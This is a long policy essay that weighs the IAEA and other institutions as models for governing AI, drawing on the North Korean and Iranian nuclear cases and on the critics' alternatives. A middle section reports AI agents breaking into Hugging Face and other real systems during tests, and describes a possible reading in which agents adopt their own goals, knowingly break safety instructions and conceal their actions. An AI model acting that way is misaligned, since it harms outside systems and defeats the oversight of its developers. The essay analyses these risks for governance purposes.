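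North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, until it collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. The plutonium probably came from some 8,000 used fuel rods that inspectors had monitored until their expulsion. The Board reported the case to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council imposed nuclear sanctions only after the test.

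North Korea's nuclear programme continues. Grossi (2025), in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, reported that the reactor at Yongbyon was probably running and that a laboratory there seemed to be separating plutonium from the reactor's fuel.

### Iran, 2002 to 2026

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed two secret nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors went there in 2003 and uncovered years of undeclared work. Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate a halt, so the Board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in violation and until February 2006 to report it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted for that report and, in December 2006, for the first sanctions.

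Years of sanctions and talks led to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted extensive inspections and limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal aimed to keep Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to make a bomb after deciding to, at around a year. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Inspectors confirmed that Iran kept to the limits at first, but it then broke them one by one as American sanctions grew. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

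On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in violation, this time for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States later joined in, and the fighting ended on 24 June. Grossi withdrew the inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president approved a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, though Grossi told the Board that a national law cannot change a country's obligations to the agency. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors were back by November at many of the sites that had not been attacked.

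The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Grossi expected June's interim peace accord to let inspectors back in, but according to Iran, the fighting restarted within three weeks.

At the end of 2026, inspectors still cannot enter the sites bombed in June 2025. In the latest quarter they inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The agency's last figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium, from before the strikes, was 440.9 kg at up to 60%. That stock contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should check it monthly but have not seen it for almost a year and a half. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that the agency does not know the exact location of another enrichment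 plant, near Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit that plant on the day the strikes began.

Iran says it will resume inspections when conditions permit. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections while Iran is under threat or attack and the agency refuses to condemn the strikes, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026).

The Board took 15 months to report the 2025 finding to the Security Council. The Statute makes such a report mandatory, but the Board put it off at five consecutive meetings to give Iran more time, according to a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The Board voted for the referral on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*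 (2026) lists Russia and China among the three against. The Council discussed the matter on 27 October. Because Russia and China can veto sanctions, observers saw the referral as largely symbolic, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), replied that nobody can open a nuclear site to inspectors while it is under attack, and that the agency had itself stopped work first. He also argued that the agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram". This last argument is weak because the Board does not need proof of diversion, but his point about access during an attack is harder to dismiss. The four governments that proposed the resolution did not mention the bombing in their joint statement, although one of them had taken part in it. They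 have since pointed out that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to inspectors returning.

### Did the agency fail?

In a June 2023 commentary for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Watson wrote that if the alarmists are right about AI and the remedy is an IAEA-style agency, "we're already doomed". Marginal Revolution also pointed to North Korea, which left when it wanted nuclear weapons. Afina and Lewis view the same history more favourably. They credit the agency with finding several violations and, except in North Korea, helping to reverse them, "including thus far in Iran", though they wrote this two years before the first strikes.

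The dates mostly suggest that the IAEA gave warning and governments either did not act on it or chose to do something else. In North Korea, inspectors found a discrepancy within months of their first visit, and governments then had 14 years before the country tested a bomb. The agency's main failure in Iran was missing Natanz, which exiles revealed in 2002. Since then it has reported most of what Iran did. The United States left the 2015 deal while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance, just as it had invaded Iraq in 2003 although inspectors had found no revived nuclear programme.

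The agency bears some responsibility, because its own Board chose to wait more than three years in one Iranian case and 15 months in the other. Watson is also right about any proposal that expects inspectors to stop a violation by reporting it. The IAEA was never able to stop violations that way, and drafters who want them stopped will have to give the job to someone else.

### Chemical weapons in Syria and Ukraine

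The nuclear cases could be unusual, so it helps to look at another inspectorate. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) compares the IAEA with the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, which has stronger inspection rights. The OPCW can inspect any member state, on 12 hours' notice if another member demands it.

These rights did not solve the problem of enforcement. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights because it had used chemical weapons, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. When Wasil wrote in November 2024, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation. Russia had failed to win re-election to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council in November 2023, months before the American finding, but it remained a member of the OPCW.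 Wasil therefore overstates the penalty in writing that Russia lost its seat at the organisation.

Wasil concludes that enforcement depends on the great powers and is especially fragile in wartime, but leaves out a more encouraging part of the Syrian case. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that identified who had carried out chemical attacks. The following year the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto there, voted to let the organisation name attackers itself. In 2020 its new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, which led to the suspension. An AI treaty could give its members this power from the start.

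### What agreed facts leave open

Brundage, who wrote during the bombing of Iran in June 2025, likes the idea of an IAEA for AI and thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material. He argues that the agency would need credibility as well as access, with an international staff, careful procedures, and a reputation for establishing facts without favouring any side. The IAEA arguably has all this, he writes, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran. The war happened anyway, because agreeing on what Iran had done did not settle how to respond.

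The remaining disagreement was about what Brundage calls the "last mile". Inspectors can measure enriched uranium, but they cannot easily establish whether a government has decided to turn it into a bomb, and American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed about whether one had. His AI example is a company that switches off an important safety feature because it slows down its work on automating AI research. An agency might know where all the company's chips are and still miss this. He also expects that an agency could track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but would find it much harder to track the top hundred.

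This argument is persuasive, although the last mile may matter less for some treaties than for others. If a treaty caps the size of training runs, a run above the cap is a violation whatever the developer intended. Intent matters when a treaty forbids a purpose, such as building cyberweapons, or when a government is deciding whether a violation justifies an attack. Drafters can avoid part of the problem by writing rules about what developers do, but frightened governments will still ask about intentions.

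The Iranian case also suggests a danger Brundage does not discuss, that an agency's list of the largest data centres would help anyone planning to bomb or hack them. Iran wrote to the IAEA in autumn 2026 about keeping its information confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on the Iranian programme. A country that fears attack has a reason to declare less, and an attack can itself reduce what inspectors know.

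### Violators with a veto

Iran and Syria needed Russia or China to protect them in the Security Council, but the United States and China, the countries most able to break an AI treaty, have their own vetoes. So do Britain and France, which also have notable developers. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions. If inspectors reported an American or Chinese training run as a violation, the accused government could veto any Council penalty.

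Smaller countries with many chips, such as the Gulf states, may have a patron to protect them if inspectors report a violation. But patrons can change. Russia and China voted to report Iran in 2006 and voted against it twenty years later, and Iran's behaviour only partly explains the change. Drafters cannot know which countries will protect each other in ten years.

In North Korea and Iran the violator was the government itself, but in AI it could well be a company that has deceived its government. This difference favours the treaty, because a government that supports it might welcome the inspectors' report and punish the company under its own law, in which case the veto would be irrelevant. The veto would still matter if the government had approved the run, or if it decided afterwards that its leading company was too important to punish.

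### Slower than the technology

The Uppsala group that proposed the three-layer inspectorate estimates that AI's cycle of change lasts 6 to 24 months. The table compares this with how long the Board took in each case. The last column is based on the earlier example of a 90-day training run that needs 32,000 H100 chips today, and on the assumption that the computing power needed falls by two-thirds each year.

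| Case | First warning or finding | Report to the Security Council | Delay | H100s needed for the same result by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Mid-1992, discrepancy | April 1993 | About 9 months | 14,000 |
| Iran, first case | August 2002, exposure | February 2006 | About 42 months | 680 |
| Iran, second case | June 2025, finding of violation | September 2026 | 15 months | 8,100 |

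Even the North Korean report, the fastest of the three, took three times as long as the training run. A delay as long as the first Iranian one would span roughly two to seven generations of AI models. By the end of it, a developer could repeat the forbidden run with about a fiftieth of the chips, and perhaps hundreds of companies could do so.

Most of this delay was political. When North Korea refused the special inspection, the Board considered the case within about two weeks, and reported the country less than three weeks after its withdrawal notice. The Board also held a special session on 2 March 2026, two days after the second war with Iran began. An AI agency could act as quickly, but only if its members wanted it to. The Iranian cases suggest they would often prefer to give diplomacy more time.

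Faster meetings would not be enough for every kind of violation. Brundage thinks it at least plausible that some dangerous changes to an AI system could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he says the most dangerous work may take months. No international body could respond in time to the fastest changes, so a treaty would need safeguards already in place, such as requiring a second person's approval before anyone can switch off a safety feature.

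### What a warning is worth without enforcement

Defenders can reply that early warning is valuable even when nobody punishes the violator. The 1992 discrepancy led to talks that froze North Korea's known plutonium production for eight years. The exposure of Natanz eventually led to a deal that, while it lasted, kept Iran about a year from a bomb. Neither result was permanent, but Wasil argues that an AI agreement may need to last only long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems.

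If inspectors reported that a developer had trained a model that was very good at hacking, governments and companies could start repairing their systems before anyone used it, and cloud companies could refuse to run it. Inspectors can also report that a feared project does not exist, which may be just as valuable when two rivals each tend to assume the worst. Brundage similarly writes that common minimum standards could give developers some breathing room, since each would know that the others were doing the basics.

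A warning can also make things worse. If inspectors report that one country has exceeded a cap and nothing happens, the others have less reason to respect the cap, and they now have official evidence that a rival is ahead. An agency that only reports would probably work best for rules most countries want to follow anyway, such as securing model weights against criminals. It would be least reliable for a cap on training, because breaking it brings a large advantage.

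### Penalties that do not need a new vote

Drafters who want more than a warning can settle the penalty before any violation occurs, when no government knows whose company will be accused. The best nuclear precedent is the "snapback" clause that came with the 2015 Iran deal. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so the veto helped enforcement instead of blocking it. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month, almost a year before the Board reported Iran through the ordinary procedure.

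Russia and China have refused to recognise the reimposed sanctions. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a new mandate for the expert panel that monitors them, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia argued that the panel had no legal basis because the 2015 resolution had expired in October 2025. The automatic clause formally restored the sanctions, but the panel monitoring them still needed a Council vote. An AI treaty should appoint and fund its monitors well in advance, for a term that does not end during a dispute.

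The penalty itself could take several forms.

| Penalty | How soon it would hurt | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off rented computing power | Within hours | Developers with their own chips |
| Stopping deliveries of new chips | After months | Countries that make their own, or have large stocks |
| Suspending the developer's national licence | At once, if the government acts | Projects that the government itself supports |
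| Releasing other members from the same limit | As soon as they start new runs | Countries that expect to win an open race |

Suspending chip supply is the penalty people propose most often, but it takes effect slowly. Suppose a country's computing power would have grown 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's has recently. If suppliers stop all deliveries, the country will be about a fifth below its expected level after 90 days and about 60% below after a year. That would seriously hinder a country planning its next models, but it would not interrupt the training run that inspectors have just found.

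National licences may be more useful. Each member could pass a law requiring its regulator to suspend a developer's licence as soon as the agency certifies a violation. Ordinary courts and police would then enforce the suspension. A government could still refuse to apply its own law, but it would have to do so openly, after the agency had published its finding.

Releasing other members from a limit resembles what happens when a treaty between two rivals breaks down. Wasil and colleagues describe the decline of New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on weapons, so the loss of inspections did not immediately start a race. Releasing members from a limit needs no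 vote by anyone else, which makes it a realistic penalty for Washington and Beijing. But it punishes a violation by allowing other members to exceed the limit too, and everyone would share the danger.

Any automatic penalty needs a trigger that rarely goes off by mistake. An anomaly in electricity data is a poor trigger because a large monitoring network would raise many false alarms. A refusal to admit inspectors is better because nobody has to judge a model or guess at a developer's intentions. The treaty could allow 48 hours after a first refusal, then require the developer's rented computing power to be suspended until inspectors get in. It would need an exception for operators who cannot admit anyone, for example during a war. Someone other than the accused government would have to decide when the exception applies, because otherwise every violator would make Najafi's argument.

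One way to test a proposal is to apply it to the warehouse case, assuming inspectors file their report with 48 days of the training run left. The drafters should be able to say what will happen in the first week if no government votes for anything, and then do the same for a warehouse in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

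## Comparing the model with the institutions critics prefer

Governments are unlikely to agree on inspectors or penalties for a danger they do not believe in. Stewart made this his main objection in 2023. He wrote that nuclear inspection developed because states faced an urgent threat and agreed on what it was, whereas nobody had yet shown a credible way AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis asked for stronger evidence the same month and saw "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk. All three recommended something other than a nuclear-style inspectorate, so the case for their alternatives depends partly on how well this view of the danger has held up.

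### Evidence and agreement in 2026

Afina and Lewis cite Hiroshima and Nagasaki as proof of what nuclear weapons can do, along with calculations that fewer than 100 warheads could make Earth uninhabitable for people. By contrast, they called many fears about AI hypothetical, which was reasonable in 2023.

Real cases now support some of those fears. Between May and July 2026, Hugging Face was hacked during an OpenAI test, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) lists three conditions that were present together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which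 its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that these two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, the newer one at a median cost of $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company's network might have been harder to compromise.

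The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers two readings of the Hugging Face breach. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four cases. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that people will stay in control.

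Afina and Lewis are still right that nobody has shown AI to be an existential danger in the way nuclear weapons are. But their description of the evidence is out of date, and so is part of Stewart's. A model that can break into a hardened network without help can carry out one of the steps needed to cause a disaster, though not all of them.

Stewart's condition is also easier to meet than theirs, because states can agree that a threat is credible before anyone proves it. For example, states signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in September 1987. About six months later, a large scientific review concluded that those chemicals were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole.

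In AI, the evidence has grown faster than the agreement. Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that at the General Assembly in September 2026, Finland's president called cooperation the best way forward and the British prime minister asked for "a single set of global principles and standards". Trump rejected any international scheme and mocked warnings of an AI takeover by comparing them to predictions about climate change. A week earlier, he had called the fear of extinction a hoax and said that the only guardrails needed were a smart president and the United States itself, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026).

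In the Security Council that week, China called for shared global governance and the United States again refused international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Council had divided along similar lines in September 2025, before the breach, when members disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to each country (CADE, *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*).

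The part of the objection about evidence is now much weaker, but the part about agreement still stands. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so the US government's refusal matters more than many supportive speeches. A later US government may take a different position, but a drafter should assume for now that Stewart's condition has not been met.

### Stewart's alternative: identify the pathways first

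According to Digital Watch, Stewart recommends identifying the specific pathways by which AI could threaten humanity's existence before devising controls. This is a sequence of steps, not an institution, so it could not verify anything or stop a dangerous project, but it would help to decide which institution is needed.

Different AI risks need different remedies. If an agent escapes from a test, developers need rules on how to isolate their test machines. If criminals download a model to plan cyberattacks, their targets need better defenses, and publishing weights may need limits. If two governments are rushing each other into building something dangerous, they need a limit that each can verify. Only the last case looks much like arms control, so a proposal to address "AI risk" in general will probably lead to the wrong agency for at least one of the three.

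The work has begun in the UN panel's brief and the British institute's tests, but waiting for it to finish is a problem. The complexity of the tasks AI can do is doubling every four to seven months, according to the UN panel's preliminary report, described in The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). If researchers took two years to agree on a list of pathways, AI would at that rate be doing tasks 11 to 64 times as complex, and the list might already be incomplete. It seems better to write controls for each pathway as soon as a case is documented, beginning with tests that are not properly isolated.

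### A scientific panel

Afina and Lewis would like an international agency for AI that resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The agency would collect fuller data, support negotiations and carry out long-term research. The IPCC itself does no new research, and governments approve each report's summary line by line.

AI now has such a body in the UN's scientific panel. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report and briefs on urgent subjects. Unlike the IPCC, the panel does not need governments to approve its findings, which makes it faster. Its brief on the Hugging Face breach came out within about two months of the breach's end. But governments can disown the panel's conclusions more easily, because they have not approved them word by word as they do IPCC summaries.

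The panel has no inspectors, so it cannot verify a developer's account or stop a project. It is not allowed to tell governments what to do in its reports, because its mandate is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It also covers only non-military AI, so a dispute between the United States and China about a military model would be outside its remit.

A panel can help governments agree on the danger, which is the condition Stewart set. Such agreement may be necessary for collective action, but the climate record shows that it is not enough. The IPCC published its first report in 1990 and governments signed a climate convention in 1992, but by the early 2020s yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% higher than in 1990.

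### Approval before release

Afina and Lewis also suggest overseeing AI products the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines, with a staged launch, thorough audits and risk assessments. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers, also include the FDA among their preferred models.

A company that wants to try a new drug on people in the United States must first send the FDA its laboratory results and a plan for the trial. The agency has 30 days to object. Trials usually start with a few dozen volunteers and grow to hundreds or thousands. The company may sell the drug only if the FDA judges the results good enough. FDA inspectors visit factories and trial sites, including foreign ones that supply the American market.

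The FDA can check a company's claims and stop its product. This makes it much tougher than the IAEA, which cannot refuse anyone a licence. People who propose an FDA for AI because they find the nuclear model excessive are therefore proposing a model that would restrict developers more.

Release may also be the wrong time to check a model. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's four incidents all happened during tests, so a regulator that looked only at finished products would have had no reason to be involved. The permission a drug company needs before its first human trial is a better precedent. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to prove that a test machine cannot reach the internet before the developer tests a model's hacking skills.

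The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, whereas a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone could test. A developer that has published a model's weights also cannot recall the copies the way a drug company can recall its pills.

Parts of this system exist for AI, but only at the national or regional level. *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (Jones, 2025) mentions the European Union's AI Act, the British institute and China's registries of algorithms. China also requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public. The EU does not approve models in advance, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate them and restrict their sale (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). An FDA for AI would do the most good in the United States, but the president has said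 he sees no need for more guardrails.

Afina and Lewis also mention a European laboratory that tests methods for detecting genetically modified food. A company that wants to sell such food in the EU has to supply a detection method that works. The same rule for AI would require developers to give outsiders a way to recognise their agents. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it might have helped the company find out whose agents were responsible. For ordinary text, though, a determined user can defeat every existing detection method.

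### Standards for aviation, radio and the sea

Horowitz and Kahn think AI should be governed like other widely available technologies. International and national rules already cover most of the areas where people might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing. Horowitz and Kahn would update those rules instead of building a new system. Their international examples in AI Frontiers are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Law of the Sea convention.

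ICAO writes safety standards for air travel, and a country that departs from one must report it. National regulators license airlines and aircraft, and ICAO audits the regulators. In 2015 its auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. Thailand inspected its airlines again, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017.

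Other countries imposed the penalty themselves, to protect their own passengers, without having to ask the Security Council to act. An AI agency could work the same way by publishing audits of national AI regulators and letting each government decide whether to admit models from a country that failed. Belfield's plan to certify national regulation is closer to this than to IAEA safeguards.

But a country can refuse to let an airliner land, whereas people can download a published model from almost anywhere. Countries that shut out Thai airlines also had plenty of others to choose from, while a government that shut out American AI would be giving up most of the best models. The EU might be able to manage without them for a while, but most countries could not.

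Another problem is that AI agents, unlike aircraft, may look for gaps in the rules. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, credits aviation, medicine and cybersecurity with learning to manage risk through incident reports, independent scrutiny and layers of protection. In the panel's statement, she warns that these practices may not be enough for AI agents as they become more capable and harder to monitor.

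Afina and Lewis suggest that an expanded ITU could fill this role. The ITU combines voluntary technical standards with binding rules on who may use which radio frequencies, which governments revise at a conference every three or four years. A fixed schedule for revision would be useful in an AI treaty, because any limit on computing power soon goes out of date. But four years between revisions would be too long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls 81-fold in four years.

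The ITU has little power over a country that breaks its rules. In 2024 one of its boards found that interference with European satellites was coming from Russia and asked Russia to stop, but it could do little more. Most countries obey the radio rules because their own broadcasts suffer when they don't. Frontier AI developers have less incentive to follow rules, since one that skips a safety test may get ahead of its competitors.

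The ITU and other standards bodies already publish AI standards. Many of these cover how an organisation manages its AI systems and do not determine whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

The Law of the Sea is an odder choice. Horowitz and Kahn presumably mean its rules on navigation, but the convention also created the International Seabed Authority, which may license mining in international waters, inspect the miners and share the proceeds among countries. On paper, this is one of the few international bodies with all four jobs that people want an AI agency to do. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 Trump ordered his officials to speed up American permits for mining there anyway. China is a member, but in 2016 it rejected a tribunal's ruling under the convention on the South China Sea. So the two countries that matter most for AI have both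 shown how little such an institution can do when a great power disagrees with it.

### Backovsky and Bryson's defence of the IAEA

Backovsky and Bryson replied to Stewart and other nuclear specialists in *Going Nuclear?* (2023), a few months after OpenAI's proposal. Both work at the Hertie School in Berlin, where Bryson is a professor of ethics and technology. They accept most of the critics' account of nuclear history, including the early failures and the system's dependence on American leadership, but think the critics spend too long on the differences between plutonium and software.

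They think the IAEA's organisation is worth copying. It has political and technical staff in one central body, its own expertise and laboratories, and a secretariat that governments cannot easily pressure. They cite Mohamed ElBaradei, who contradicted the United States in 2003 when he told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no nuclear weapons in Iraq. The invasion went ahead, so the episode is better evidence of the agency's honesty than of its influence.

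They compare this with the Global Partnership on AI, which had 29 members when they wrote and where Bryson had served as an expert. The first Trump administration insisted on terms that kept the partnership from developing high-level norms or policy. The partnership's steering committee interpreted those terms so strictly that the experts could not study AI governance at all for at least three years. At the 2022 meeting in Tokyo, members spent much of their time trying unsuccessfully to persuade one member to admit another country.

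This is a first-hand account by someone who was clearly frustrated. It is convincing about the partnership but less so about the remedy. Governments weakened the group by limiting what it could do, and they could put the same limits on a central agency.

Backovsky and Bryson's better argument is that an AI agency should start early, so that it is ready when governments want a treaty. The IAEA is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it already had the expertise to inspect when the treaty came into force. This answers Stewart fairly well. He may be right that states will not act until they agree on the threat, but if they agree after some disaster, they will not want to wait ten years for trained inspectors.

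They also point out that American opposition need not be final, since a hostile government can change its mind quickly. In 1985 the Reagan administration wholly rejected the idea of a body like the IPCC. Three years later it helped to found the IPCC, after American and international officials had persuaded it that the panel would be valuable. The panel built on the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization, neither of which was working well on its own. However, the IPCC only asked governments to listen to scientists, which is a much smaller request than asking them to admit inspectors to their leading companies.

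### What a comparison can teach

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on different grounds. In the 43 works she reviewed, researchers often learn from nuclear history precisely because AI is different. She describes three uses that do not depend on the technologies being alike: the comparison provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, offers examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss.

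One warning concerns secrecy. Ord, one of the researchers she covers, found that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concludes that an AI developer should not put off safety work until just before it builds a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and leave little time. Stafford and colleagues adapted models of nuclear arms races to a technology race and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Neither lesson depends on having an inspectorate or on AI requiring a material like plutonium.

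Hatz's review cannot show how often the comparison misleads people, because it includes only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. It would mostly exclude authors who looked at the history and found nothing useful. Her argument is compatible with the critics'. Stewart, Afina and Lewis object to copying an institution, and one use she describes for the comparison is finding out why the copy would fail.

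Specialists from both fields reached a similar position when more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and research institutes met in Washington on 10 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises their discussion. Participants found the comparison informative but incomplete, and doubted that anyone could create a full AI counterpart to the nuclear nonproliferation system. They noted that nuclear weapons would certainly cause catastrophe if countries used them, while the risks from AI are uncertain and keep changing. They also cited the leading role of private companies in AI.

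Participants at the meeting saw more promise in small steps, such as agreed limits on especially dangerous uses, shared methods for testing models, and regular talks between experts from rival countries. The aim would be to build up layers of governance over time. Participants also warned against treating "AI" as one thing, and asked people to specify which system they mean, what it does and what humans still control. This is close to Stewart's advice about pathways.

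Aguirre's campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, paid for the event. The participants were sceptical of the strongest kind of international institution, so the funding does not seem to have determined their conclusion. But much of the day was about the use of AI in nuclear forces, and the report does not give the number of participants who held each opinion. The meeting also took place before the Hugging Face breach, so some participants might trust voluntary steps less today.

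Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already predicted that the world would end up with several overlapping institutions for AI instead of a single agency. Backovsky and Bryson see this overlap as the problem, because the existing bodies compete and none has enough authority. Both may be right that the overlap is likely and harmful, though it should do less harm if each institution has a clearly separate job.

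### Who could do which job

The table compares the IAEA and the critics' alternatives on the four jobs that proposals give to an AI agency. It leaves out Stewart's research programme because the programme would do none of these jobs.

| Institution | Standards | Inspection | Restriction | Sharing benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes, mostly advisory | Yes, where a state has agreed | Only through conditions on its own help | Yes |
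| IPCC | No | No | No | Knowledge only |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No | No | No | Knowledge only |
| FDA | Yes, binding in one country | Yes, of companies | Yes, on trials and sales | No |
| ICAO | Yes, with declared exceptions | Yes, of national regulators | No, but other states may act on its audits | Some training and technical help |
| ITU | Yes, some of them binding | Very little | Only through rules that states apply themselves | Some help with networks |
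| International Seabed Authority | Yes, for members | Yes, on paper | Yes, for members | Yes, on paper |

A drafter who replaces the IAEA with one or more of these models can test the choice on the Hugging Face breach. The drafter should state in the proposal who would have had to approve OpenAI's test, who could have checked beforehand that the machines were isolated, and who could have ordered the company to stop once the agents got out. If the answer to all three is the US government, the drafter has designed a national regulator and should explain what the international body is for.
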